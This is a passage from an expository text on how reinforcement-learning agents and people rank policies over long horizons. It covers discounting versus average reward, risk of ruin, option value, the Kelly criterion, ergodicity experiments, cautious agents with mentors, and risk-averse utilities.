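For example, suppose a robot alternates between two rooms that it can't tell apart, so it must always turn left or always turn right. Turning left pays 3 in the first room and 0 in the second. Turning right pays 0 in the first and 2 in the second. At γ = 0.5, the policies have these values:

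| Policy | Value from the first room | Value from the second room | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Always right | 1.3 | 2.7 | 1 |

Turning left is better from the first room and turning right is better from the second, so neither policy ranks above the other.

One way to get a single number is to weight the value of each state by the share of time the agent spends there. The robot spends half its time in each room, so left scores 3 and right scores 2, exactly twice their average rewards. Naik and colleagues show that this is no coincidence. If d(s) is the long-run share of time in state s under the policy, and V(s) is the discounted value from s, then

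Σ d(s)V(s) = g/(1 − γ)

If the starting state is drawn from a policy's long-run state probabilities d, every later state has the same probabilities. The expected reward at each step is therefore the policy's average reward g, and the discounted total is g/(1 − γ). Since the factor 1/(1 − γ) is the same for all policies, the discounted total ranks them in the same order as average reward, whatever the discount factor γ.

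Common learning algorithms don't maximise average reward, because they choose the action with the highest discounted value from the current state. Naik and colleagues give the example of an agent that repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 at once and a reward of 2 later. If each choice takes five steps and the reward of 2 comes on the fifth, the average rewards per step are 0.2 and 0.4. An algorithm with a discount factor γ below about 0.84 will still keep choosing the reward of 1.

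A defender of discounting can restore a full ranking by fixing the probability of each starting state. The score J(π) already does this, since an MDP includes the starting probabilities μ₀. Dewanto and Gallagher describe the same objective for a common family of learning methods, and note that the resulting policy may not be best from other starting states. The robot, for example, should always turn left if its chance of starting in the first room is above 20%, and always turn right if the chance is lower.

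Naik and colleagues object that this gives too much weight to the early part of an agent's life, especially if the agent never returns to where it started. The objection is weak for a person planning the rest of their life, because they have to start from where they are. It is stronger for a designer, who would prefer the left-turning policy when the robot is in the first room and the right-turning policy one step later. Exponential discounting normally prevents such reversals, but only if the agent can act differently in different states.

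Average reward avoids the problem only under certain conditions. Naik and colleagues assume that the agent's starting state doesn't affect the share of time it spends in each state in the long run. Ruin violates this assumption, since the careful policy's average is 1 if it starts in the working state and 0 if it starts in the ruined one. With several traps, one policy might have the higher average from one starting state, and a second policy from another. Ranking them would then again require probabilities for the starting states.

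### Totals that keep overtaking each other

Bowling and colleagues compare policies over endless runs by their undiscounted running totals of reward, ranking one policy above another if its total eventually stays ahead for good. They prove that a policy with a higher average reward always ranks higher. So does a policy with an equal average and a higher bias, provided neither bias sum keeps oscillating. Economists call a similar rule the overtaking criterion and use it to compare endless paths of consumption without discounting later years.

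Some pairs of policies never settle into an order. Suppose one produces stream P and the other stream Q:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in P | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Running total of P | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Reward in Q | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Running total of Q | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

P is ahead by 1 after every odd step, and Q is ahead by 1 after every even step, so neither stays ahead. The rule leaves them unranked, which is different from a tie.

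The gap appears even though the person's preferences over finite histories are complete. After any number of steps, they can say which total is larger. An endless policy has no last step at which to compare totals, so completeness for finite histories doesn't guarantee completeness for policies. Bowling and colleagues describe their rule as just one simple way to handle endless runs and cite alternatives by Matthew Sobel and by Pitis.

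The difference between the running totals alternates between 1 and −1, so averaging it over time would make this case a tie. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) notes that this averaged version of overtaking is equivalent to bias optimality. Both streams have the same bias, −1/2.

Blackwell's criterion ranks P first. The discounted value of P is (1 + γ²)/(1 − γ²) and that of Q is 2γ/(1 − γ²), so P is ahead by

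(1 − γ)/(1 + γ)

This is positive for every γ below 1, though it is only about 0.05 at γ = 0.9 and disappears as γ approaches 1. The rules therefore give different answers in the two cases:

| Rule | 1,000 zeros and then 1s, or 1s throughout | P or Q |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | Tie | Tie |
| Bias | 1s throughout | Tie |
| Eventually higher running total | 1s throughout | No ranking |
| Blackwell optimality | 1s throughout | P |

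### Stability and learning

A policy with a high average reward need not provide a steady life. One that earns 0 for 1,000 steps and 2 for the next 1,000, repeating forever, ties with one that earns 1 at every step. Only the long-run pattern matters, however much the rewards vary within it. ("Separate attitudes to delay, variation and risk" discusses people who mind the variation.)

A tiny change in behaviour can also greatly change the average, as Grand-Clément and Petrik warn. Suppose a careful agent acts boldly by mistake once in a thousand steps. It is now certain to be ruined eventually, so its average falls from 1 to 0, the same as if it were always bold. Its discounted value at γ = 0.99 falls only from 100 to about 99.6. Average reward is therefore a poor guide for people, who can reduce their mistakes but not eliminate them.

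A Blackwell-optimal policy is stable in another way, since it remains the best policy as γ rises towards 1. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) extends the idea to agents that also care about risk. This stability applies only to changes in patience, so an agent that is slightly wrong about its environment may still choose the wrong policy.

Bias-optimal choices are especially sensitive to such errors. In an example from Boone and Tuynman, one policy earns 2 per step in the long run and the other earns 2 + θ, where θ is unknown and may be positive, negative or zero. The first policy is better if θ is exactly 0, because it earns more at the beginning, but the second is better if θ is even slightly above 0. The agent cannot confirm from any finite amount of noisy data that θ is exactly 0, so it can never be sure that early rewards should decide the choice.

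Boone and Tuynman's algorithm deals with this by treating policies as tied when the estimated differences between them are small enough. The tolerance after t steps is t^(−1/4), which is 0.1 after 10,000 steps and 0.01 after 100 million. They prove that the probability of recommending a wrong policy shrinks to 0, whether the aim is average reward, bias or Blackwell optimality. But an algorithm can stop after a finite time with a guarantee of reliability only if a single policy satisfies the standard equations for the best average and bias. In other environments, its recommendation may already be correct, but there is no way to confirm it.

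These results assume that the agent can always reach any state from any other. Boone and Tuynman explain that a learner has to explore everywhere and shouldn't be penalized for falling into a trap along the way. The assumption is reasonable for studying how fast agents learn, but it excludes the possibility of ruin.

*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) makes a slightly weaker assumption, which allows some states that the agent leaves for good whatever it does. Its method turns certain long-run goals into average rewards, so that an agent can learn without restarts. The method can also maximise an ordinary average reward among the policies most likely to achieve the goal. It only handles goals that remain achievable after any finite sequence of steps, such as visiting a place infinitely often. "Never enter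 ruin" doesn't qualify, because a single step can violate it permanently.

*Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* studies environments in which the long-run average can depend on where the agent starts, as it must if there is a trap. It outlines an approximate method for finding nearly bias-optimal policies. The method first estimates the best averages and biases, then solves a second average-reward problem using only actions nearly consistent with those estimates.

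## Ruin, irreversible choices and compound growth

In the careful-or-bold example, a high discount factor was enough to make the agent avoid ruin, because the sum of rewards already includes all the rewards it would lose. Such an agent's caution depends on how good its future is and how much weight it gives that future.

### What a risk of ruin costs

In the running example, bold behaviour pays 2 with a 5% chance of ruin. More generally, let it pay b with a chance p of ruin immediately afterwards, while careful behaviour still pays 1. Always being careful is worth 1/(1 − γ) and always being bold is worth b/(1 − (1 − p)γ), so boldness wins exactly when

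(b − 1)(1 − γ) > pγ

Dividing both sides by 1 − γ gives

b − 1 > p × γ/(1 − γ)

The left side is the extra reward from one bold step. The right side is the chance of ruin multiplied by the value of a careful future, counted from the next step. Setting b = 2 and p = 0.05 gives the earlier threshold for γ of about 0.952.

| γ | Value of a careful future | Bold reward needed to justify a 5% risk | Largest risk worth taking for a reward of 2 |
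|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 1.45 | 11.1% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 5.95 | 1.01% |
| 0.999 | 999 | 50.95 | 0.10% |

An agent that expects little future reward has less to lose. If careful behaviour yields only 0.1 per step, the careful future at γ = 0.99 is worth 9.9, and a 5% risk of losing it lowers the expected value by about 0.5. The bold action adds 1.9, so the agent takes the risk. That may be reasonable for someone deciding only for themselves. It is more worrying in a machine whose ruin would hurt other people, because the formula includes only the reward the agent would lose.

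*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the reckless choice seems better on average. A delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but carries a 1% chance per trip that someone in a crowd destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe route 80, but a robot that keeps taking the direct route will almost surely be destroyed.

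Maximising the expected total favours the direct route here only because the comparison covers a single trip; over a long enough period, it favours the safe route. A robot that always takes the direct route has an expected lifetime total of about 8,900 points, while the safe robot's total grows without limit. The safe robot's expected total is ahead from the 23rd trip onwards. Even if the direct robot makes twice as many trips in the same time, the safe robot overtakes it after about 1,900 time steps.

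### The value of waiting

Some irreversible choices only remove an option. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows what preserving it will be worth. They showed that the chance to learn more adds to the value of preservation, even for someone who is neutral about risk.

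Suppose a government can dam a valley now or one period later, and can never remove the dam. The dam yields 10 in each period. The wild valley yields 8 in the first period and then either 16 or 0, with equal probability. The government will learn which before the second period starts.

| Plan | First period | Second period | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Never build | 8 | 16 or 0 | 16 |
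| Wait, then decide | 8 | 16 or 10 | 21 |

Waiting is better than either building the dam now or never building it, because the government can keep the valley if it turns out to be valuable and build the dam if it doesn't. A government that compares only the other two options will build now.

The OECD explains that this effect requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Removing any one of them from the example makes it best to build at once:

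- If the wild valley is certain to yield 8 in the second period, waiting gives at most 18.
- If the government can remove the dam at no cost, building now and then choosing again gives 10 + 13 = 23.
- If no news arrives before the second decision, waiting again gives at most 18.

*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes two economic measures of what waiting is worth. Quasi-option value, which descends from Arrow and Fisher, is the value of learning if the valley is preserved, which here is 21 − 18 = 3. The option value used in investment theory is the net value of preserving the valley when learning is possible, which is 21 − 20 = 1.

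"Wait, then decide" is a policy, and its expected return already includes the benefit of what the agent learns while waiting. An agent that compares policies therefore doesn't need a bonus for keeping its options open. Comparing fixed sequences of actions misses this benefit, because a fixed sequence can't respond to new information.

This kind of caution can also conflict with risk aversion. Building now gives 20 for certain, while waiting gives 24 or 18. Someone who cared only about the worst case would build now and lose the valley for good. The argument doesn't always favour nature either. The OECD points out that spending can also be irreversible. A fishing fleet, for example, has few other uses. If protecting a valley required expensive equipment with no other use, the value of waiting could count against protection.

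### Bets that compound

When gains and losses multiply, an agent can head towards ruin without suffering a disaster. Suppose that each round, a fair coin toss multiplies a gambler's wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But over many rounds about half the tosses are tails, and one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical gambler therefore loses about 5.1% a round.

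After two rounds, the four equally likely results are 2.25, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.36 times the original wealth. The mean is about 1.10, but only one gambler in four is ahead. As the rounds go on, fewer gamblers are ahead, but their fortunes grow large enough to keep the mean rising.

The gambler can do better by staking only a fraction f of their wealth each round. Heads then multiplies wealth by 1 + 0.5f and tails by 1 − 0.4f. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the long-run growth rate is the average logarithm of these factors:

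G(f) = ½ ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4f)

Growth is fastest where the slope of G is zero:

0.5/(1 + 0.5f) = 0.4/(1 − 0.4f), and so f = 0.25

At this stake the factors are 1.125 and 0.9. Their geometric mean, √(1.125 × 0.9), is about 1.0062, so wealth typically grows by about 0.6% a round. The table shows what happens to £100 over 100 rounds.

| Stake each round | Mean final wealth | Median final wealth | Chance of finishing ahead |
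|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | £346 | £186 | 69% |
| 50% | £1,181 | £100 | 46% |
| 100% | £13,150 | £0.52 | 14% |

John Kelly of Bell Labs published the general rule in 1956, and investors call it the Kelly criterion. It also maximises the average of an ordinary reward, the logarithm of the factor by which wealth changes each round. That average is G(f), which is highest at a stake of 25%. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the rule never stakes everything on a bet that could lose everything.

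### Whether growth should replace expectation

In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019), the physicist Ole Peters goes further than Kelly. A quantity is ergodic if its average over many parallel runs at one moment equals its average over time in a single run. Changes in wealth are not ergodic in the coin game, where the average over runs rises while almost every run falls towards zero. Peters argues that each person lives through only one run, so people should maximise the growth rate of their wealth over time. This means maximising expected wealth when gains add up and the expected logarithm of wealth when they multiply. He attributes many puzzles in economics to neglecting the difference between the two averages.

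Peters traces expected value to Pascal and Fermat, who used it to decide what was fair, and notes that others soon used it to guide behaviour. The average over runs still has a practical meaning for people who share their wealth. If two gamblers stake everything on separate coins and split their combined wealth equally after each round, their typical loss falls from 5.1% to about 0.2% a round. With three gamblers, wealth typically grows by about 1.6% a round.

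The economist Paul Samuelson had objected to treating growth as the goal long before Peters wrote. In the long run, a gambler who stakes 25% will almost certainly end up richer than one who always stakes some other fraction. Samuelson's point was that "almost certainly richer" is not the same as "better off", because it ignores how much richer or poorer the gambler might be. The best stake depends on how the gambler values final wealth:

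| Utility of final wealth | Best stake | Typical growth per round |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth itself | 100% | −5.1% |
| Square root of wealth | 50% | 0% |
| Logarithm of wealth | 25% | 0.62% |
| −1 divided by wealth | 12.5% | 0.47% |

These stakes are the same for ten rounds as for ten thousand, so a longer game is no reason to switch to the logarithm. The gambler who uses the square root is risk-averse in the usual sense, yet their wealth typically doesn't grow. Someone who finds that result absurd has learned that the square root doesn't describe their preferences. But the higher growth rate can't settle the choice between the last two rows for someone who would give up some growth for a smaller chance of loss.

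*Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) replied to Peters, and the dispute is partly about what economists had assumed. Expected utility theory doesn't require averages over runs to match averages over time, because its axioms can apply to gambles over whole lives. Economists have also considered logarithmic utility since Daniel Bernoulli proposed it in 1738. Peters adds a reason for choosing the logarithm when wealth compounds, but that reason applies only to people who want the fastest growth.

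### Experiments with adding and multiplying gambles

Peters's theory predicts that a person will be more risk-averse when gains multiply than when they add. Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, tested this on 18 people over two days. Participants started each day with 1,000 Danish kroner (about $155) and watched abstract images change their wealth. On one day, each image added or subtracted a fixed sum of up to 428 kroner. On the other, each image multiplied their wealth by a factor between about one half and two.

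The participants then made 312 choices a day inside a brain scanner. Each choice was between two pairs of images, and a fair coin toss determined which image in the chosen pair took effect. The researchers hid the results and applied ten of them, picked at random, at the end of the day.

The gamble that maximises wealth differs from the one that maximises its logarithm in only 25 of the 312 choices. In those 25, participants chose the gamble that maximises the logarithm 72% of the time on the multiplying day and 49% of the time on the adding day. The first figure supports the theory, but the second is what one would expect from people with no preference. Meder and colleagues also used all the choices to estimate each person's risk aversion, on a scale where 0 means maximising wealth and 1 means maximising its logarithm. The most likely values were 0.15 on the adding day and 1.15 on the multiplying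 day.

Critics, including Doctor and colleagues, pointed to other differences between the two days. Participants couldn't see their wealth while choosing, so they may have imagined different amounts. The researchers had also kept wealth between 0 and 5,000 kroner during the learning phase, which removed more of the lucky runs on the multiplying day and more of the unlucky ones on the adding day. In a separate experiment, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues found greater risk aversion with multiplying gambles only when people had to decide quickly (*The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, 2022).

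Peters and several colleagues responded with a larger, preregistered experiment. In *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026) analysed 58 participants who could see their wealth throughout, and each choice changed it immediately. Risk aversion was about 0.10 when gambles added to or subtracted from wealth and 1.06 when they multiplied it, and it was higher with the multiplying gambles for all 58 participants. Those who were more cautious in one setting also tended to be more cautious in the other (correlation 0.44).

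This is good evidence that people adjust to the way gains accumulate, at least in a game where they can't lose their own money. It is weaker evidence against expected utility. Skjold and colleagues compared Peters's theory with a model in which each person applies one fixed utility function to every gamble separately. Someone who plans several gambles ahead could have a fixed utility for final wealth and still choose differently in the two settings. The experiments show what people do, not whether growth is worth pursuing, which was Samuelson's question.

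Other people stray further from the growth-maximising choice. Skjold and colleagues cite an experiment by Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey in which participants bet repeatedly on a biased coin. They staked about 15% of their wealth on average, near the growth-maximising 20%, but stakes varied widely between people and between rounds.

### Learning agents in the coin game

Baumann and colleagues report that when a widely used learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, plays the same coin game with wealth as its return, it does better than a gambler who stakes everything, but its wealth still shrinks. Using average reward instead doesn't fix this, because it averages over runs before taking the long-run limit and so also recommends staking everything.

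A designer who knows that wealth multiplies can simply use its logarithm. Baumann and colleagues review three methods for agents that have to discover how their rewards accumulate:

- The agent can learn a transformation of its return from data and then maximise the changes in the transformed return. This produces a winning policy in the coin game, but the agent first needs a record of how its return developed over a run.
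- The agent can maximise a weighted mixture of expected return and estimated growth. It estimates growth from the geometric mean of recent results. The method works only where the agent has a limited list of actions, and the designer has to choose the weight and the number of recent results.
- The agent can face the same choice many times in a row before it updates its policy, so that it experiences the effects of compounding.

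The last method changes which risks the agent accepts. Suppose it can keep its wealth or take a bet that multiplies it by 1.5 or 0.6, but the coin may be biased. An agent that maximises expected wealth bets if the chance of losing is below about 56%, while one that maximises growth bets only if it is below about 44%. Repeated choices within one training run move the agent from the first threshold towards the second.

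*Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023) also tests the learned transformation on two simulated control tasks, changing the physical model between training and testing. The transformation slightly improved results at balancing a pole on a cart. When the task was to move a robot arm to a target, only the agent with the transformation learned a successful policy. Baumann and colleagues caution that all three methods have so far been applied only to simple environments. In a more complex one, the right transformation might depend on the agent's state and actions.

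### When the agent doesn't know the danger

The ruin threshold depends on the hazard p, so an agent can apply it only if it knows p. Not knowing p can make a maximising agent bolder. At γ = 0.99, an agent that knows the hazard is 2.5% per step will refuse to act boldly for a reward of 2, since always being bold is worth about 58 and always being careful is worth 100. Now suppose the hazard is equally likely to be 0 or 5%. The average is still 2.5%, but always being bold is worth 200 in the safe world and 33.6 in the dangerous one, for a mean of about 117. The agent therefore acts boldly, and each step it survives strengthens its belief that the world is safe. In half of all cases the hazard is actually 5%, and the agent is eventually ruined.

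This agent at least weighs the danger against the possible gain. Researchers often set a stricter requirement, that a learner eventually act as well as possible in whatever environment it faces. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, the value of its policy approaches the best value available from its current position. An agent in a trap can meet this standard, because nothing better is available from there.

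Cohen and colleagues' theorem assumes that no agent can get nearly the maximum reward forever in the true environment. Under this assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become impossible for the agent to bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second result incapacitation, because an agent that can do much in the real world could normally also destroy itself.

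Cohen and colleagues' proof starts from an action the agent has tried only a few times, such as jumping off a cliff. The agent's experience is consistent with a world in which one more jump brings maximum reward forever. An agent that must be optimal in every possible world can't ignore this one, so it has to keep jumping for as long as it can. If each jump has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 jumps is below 0.7%, and that chance keeps falling towards zero with further jumps.

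An agent that maximises expected reward according to its own beliefs can stop exploring. In another example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action either gives 0 forever or gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a 50% belief that the second action will always give 0, and γ is 0.9. Trying the second action at the start raises the agent's expected value, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, its belief that the action will always give 0 rises to about 99%, and another attempt is no longer worth the lost reward. Because the agent doesn't try everything, it may miss a real improvement. How safe this makes it depends on its initial beliefs, as shown by the earlier agent that thought the world had an even chance of being safe.

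### A pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent for environments whose dangers nobody can list in advance. The agent assigns a probability to each of many models of the world and updates these probabilities as it learns. It then selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It rates each policy by its lowest expected reward under any of the selected models and chooses the policy with the highest rating.

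Suppose the agent in the two-state example assigns 90% probability to the world where boldness is harmless and 10% to the world with a 5% hazard. With β = 0.8, it considers only the harmless world and acts boldly. With β = 0.95, it considers both. Boldness is worth 33.6 in the hazardous world and carefulness is worth 100 in either, so the agent is careful. An agent that averaged over both worlds would value boldness at about 183 and take the risk. Both agents use the same reward, so the pessimist's extra caution comes entirely from how it handles uncertainty about the world.

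Such an agent has little reason to try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who can be a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent lets the mentor decide when it estimates that the mentor might do much better than the agent's own worst case, or when every action has a worst-case value of zero. Over time, the agent performs at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it defers falls to zero. It can also surpass the mentor. If the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and another worth 0.5, the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

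The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event, the agent's set of models includes one that matches the real world exactly until the event occurs and gives zero reward from then on. No experience can rule this model out before the event happens. If β is high enough, the model stays among those the agent considers, so causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or asks the mentor. The proof about curiosity instead uses an imagined world in which the untried action leads to maximum reward forever.

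The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w)

Here w is the agent's initial belief in the true model, and c is its initial belief in the zero-reward version divided by w. If c × w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor make all the early decisions, which would raise the agent's belief in the true model before it acts alone.

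The designers don't have to describe the catastrophe they fear, provided a computer could recognise it within set limits on time and memory, but they must trust the mentor not to cause it. The guarantee also covers beneficial events, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely to be the first to try a new medicine unless the mentor makes that choice. Cohen and Hutter offer no practical version for complex environments, because the calculations are manageable only when the set of world-models is very simple.

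## Risk aversion about the total

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent is careful because it doesn't know how the world works, but a risk-averse person may be careful even when they know all the odds. To express this attitude, one can apply a concave utility function f to the whole return G before averaging, so that a policy's score is E[f(G)] instead of E[G].

One objection is that risk aversion about total reward makes no sense if reward already measures how much an outcome matters. Twice the reward then matters twice as much, so an even chance of 10 or nothing is worth exactly as much as a sure 5. On this view, someone who prefers a sure 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing has given the 11 too high a number.

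In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome named the principle behind this objection "Bernoulli's hypothesis". It holds that one option is at least as good for a person as another exactly when it gives them at least as much expected good. Whether the hypothesis rules out risk aversion about reward depends on what the reward measures.

| What the number measures | Source of its scale | Room for risk aversion |
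|---|---|---|
| An amount of something, such as money or fish | Counting | Yes |
| Utility | The person's choices among gambles | None, by definition |
| How good something is for the person | A comparison that involves no gambles | Disputed |

In an example from Skalse and Abate, the number is an amount of money. Most people would take a sure $900,000 over an even chance of $2,000,000 or nothing, although the gamble has a mean of $1,000,000. One reason is that $2,000,000 is less than twice as good as $900,000. If benefit is the square root of the money, the sure sum scores about 949 and the gamble averages about 707. These people may be maximising expected benefit, as Bernoulli's hypothesis requires, without being averse to risk in benefit itself. They would then avoid the gamble because benefit is a concave function of money.

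If the numbers are utilities, they come from the person's choices among gambles. If getting nothing has a utility of 0 and the sure reward has a utility of 5, a person who turns down the 50-50 gamble shows that its prize has a utility below 10, whatever number the designer assigned to it.

The dispute concerns measures of good that don't come from gambles. Suppose someone judges one minute of strong pain to be as bad as four minutes of weak pain. They might still prefer a sure minute of weak pain to a 25% chance of a minute of strong pain. Under Bernoulli's hypothesis, that preference is a mistake. Broome suggested that amounts of good may get part of their meaning from how people weigh risks, in which case judgements about duration alone don't determine the scale. A critic can answer that the hypothesis then holds only because its defenders adjust the scale to fit people's choices.

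This dispute matters less to someone designing a reward than one might expect. Even if the objection is correct, it implies only that the designer should give each whole history the right number. But an MDP needs a number for each step, and the right number for a step can depend on what happened before it.

### The same gamble after different pasts

Let f be the square root of the undiscounted total. The table compares a sure 5 with an even chance of 11 or nothing, for different amounts the agent has already collected.

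| Collected so far | Expected utility of the sure 5 | Expected utility of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24 | 1.66 |
| 10.125 | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| 20 | 5.00 | 5.02 |

With nothing collected, the agent should take the sure 5, and with more than 10.125 collected it should gamble. The square root is steep near zero and flattens out, so a bad result lowers utility most when the agent has collected nothing else. These preferences satisfy the four expected utility axioms but violate memorylessness, because putting the same past before two futures can reverse which one the agent prefers.

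A Markov reward can't reproduce the switch if the state doesn't show the total. Suppose the agent receives 0 or 20 with equal probability and then faces the choice, in the same state either way.

| Policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Always take the sure 5 | 3.618 |
| Always gamble | 3.339 |
| Take the sure 5 after 0, gamble after 20 | 3.628 |

Under any Markov reward, the sure option has one value, a, and the gamble has one value, b. The policy in the last row takes each of them half the time, so its second step is worth (a + b)/2. That can't be greater than both a and b, so the reward can't make this policy better than both of the others.

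Here the loss from ignoring the past is small enough that a designer might accept it. The best policy is worth as much as a sure total of 13.16, and always taking the sure 5 is worth as much as a sure total of 13.09.

Paying the square root of each separate reward is not a way out. Under that rule, 16 followed by 0 scores 4, while 8 followed by 8 scores about 5.66. Both totals are 16 and neither involves any risk, so the rule penalises unevenness over time. ("Separate attitudes to delay, variation and risk" discusses that preference.)

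### No concave function of the return

Skalse and Abate prove a general result of this kind. Take two Markov rewards for the same states and actions, with the same discount factor γ of at least 0.5. Let G₁ and G₂ be the returns they give to a trajectory. If G₁ and G₂ put all endless trajectories in the same order, there are constants a and b, with b above 0, such that for every trajectory

G₁ = a + bG₂

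The two returns can therefore differ only in their zero point and their unit. A utility such as the square root preserves the order of returns but bends the scale, so no Markov reward has the square root of another reward's return as its own return. Skalse and Abate list the usual risk-averse utilities that this excludes:

- exponential, −e^(−λG)
- powers of G, including the square root
- the logarithm of G
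- quadratic, G − λG², for returns up to 1/(2λ), beyond which it would fall

An example with γ = 0.5 shows why. Suppose three actions give rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Receiving 1 forever gives a return of 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, and receiving 2 once and then 0 forever also gives 2. A second reward that orders trajectories in the same way must keep this tie. If it assigns l, m and h to the three actions, then 2m = h + l, so m must be halfway between l and h. Taking square roots of the original rewards would change the two returns to 2 and about 1.41, which breaks the tie.

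The same argument works for any three rewards, as long as some sequence of the highest and lowest has exactly the same return as repeating the middle one forever. The proof requires γ ≥ 0.5 to guarantee that such a sequence exists. With γ in that range, choosing which steps give the highest reward can produce every return between the two extremes, much as the digits 0 and 1 can write any number in binary. When γ is lower, some returns in between may be impossible to produce.

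Skalse and Abate say it is unclear whether their condition on γ is strictly necessary. A small example shows that some lower limit on γ is necessary. At γ = 0.1, if every reward is 0, 1 or 2, the rewards are the digits of the return, so 1, 2, 0, 2 gives 1.202. Replacing every 2 with a 3 never changes which of two such returns is larger. The two reward functions therefore order all trajectories the same way, although 0, 1, 3 is not a rescaled version of 0, 1, 2. This exception is of little use to a prudent agent, since an agent with γ = 0.1 almost ignores the future.

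### Trajectories that can't happen

The theorem's most demanding premise is that the two returns rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, including those that are impossible in the environment. In the two-state example, the impossible trajectories include those in which the agent goes from ruin back to work. A designer who cares about one environment could require the same order only for the trajectories that are possible there.

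Skalse and Abate consider a tree-shaped environment, where the agent can reach each state by only one route and rewards stop at the ends of the branches. They show that a Markov reward can then make the return equal any function of the original return, because the state reveals the whole past. They still prefer the stricter premise, because constructing such a reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment, while reinforcement learning is supposed to work in unknown ones. The same reward would also lead to different behaviour in other environments.

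That is a good reason for someone who builds a robot to work in many places. It is a weaker reason for a person planning one life, who never returns to exactly the same state because they are older and remember more. Their bank balance may already record the total that matters. For them, the theorem mainly shows that a description of the situation has to include some information about the past.

### Adding the total so far to the state

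The usual reply is to provide that trace deliberately. If c is the total collected so far, the augmented state is the pair (s, c), and the reward for collecting r becomes the change in utility:

f(c + r) − f(c)

Over three steps that start from zero, the new rewards add up to

[f(r₀) − f(0)] + [f(r₀ + r₁) − f(r₀)] + [f(r₀ + r₁ + r₂) − f(r₀ + r₁)] = f(r₀ + r₁ + r₂) − f(0)

The middle terms cancel, as they do for the history-dependent reward, but this reward depends on one number instead of the whole history. After 20, the sure 5 gives a reward of √25 − √20, or 0.528, and the gamble gives 0.548 on average. An agent that maximises the expected sum of these rewards will therefore gamble after 20 and take the sure 5 after 0.

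This doesn't contradict the theorem. The theorem would apply in the larger state space only if we also counted trajectories in which the recorded total jumps from 25 back to 0, which never happens in a real run.

The amount of computation needed depends on how many totals are possible. If each step gives a reward of 0 or 1, there are only 101 possible totals after 100 steps without discounting. With γ = 0.9, every sequence of rewards has its own discounted total, so there are more than a million after 20 steps. In practice, an agent has to treat the total as continuous and approximate. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, report that algorithms with this extra dimension still need much more computation.

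The designer also has to know f and decide when counting begins. An agent that starts from zero every morning always takes the sure 5. An agent that counts over 100 mornings does better to gamble every time, because the square root of its total then averages about 23.4, compared with 22.4 if it always takes the sure 5. Both agents use the same f, but only the first looks cautious. A person who says they are risk-averse about "the total" therefore also has to say which total they mean to describe their attitude fully.

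### What a running total makes possible

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* gives a version for discounted returns, with a running record called the stock:

new stock = (old stock + reward)/γ

Dividing by γ converts past earnings into units of present reward. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 9 now becomes a stock of 10 at the next step, because a reward of 10 at that step would add the same amount to the return.

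The stock alone is enough to keep track of a utility if, for some α between 0 and 1, every total x satisfies

f(γx) = αf(x) + (1 − α)f(0)

The square root does, with α = √γ. One can then replace the original reward with

αf(new stock) − f(old stock) + (1 − α)f(0)

and discount by α instead of γ. For example, suppose the agent collects 9 and then 6 at γ = 0.9, for a return of 9 + 0.9 × 6 = 14.4. The new rewards are 3 and about 0.84, and α is about 0.949. Their discounted sum is 3 + 0.949 × 0.84, or about 3.79, which is the square root of 14.4. Utilities that fail the condition need a second record. An agent could keep both the discounted total so far and the number of steps taken, for instance.

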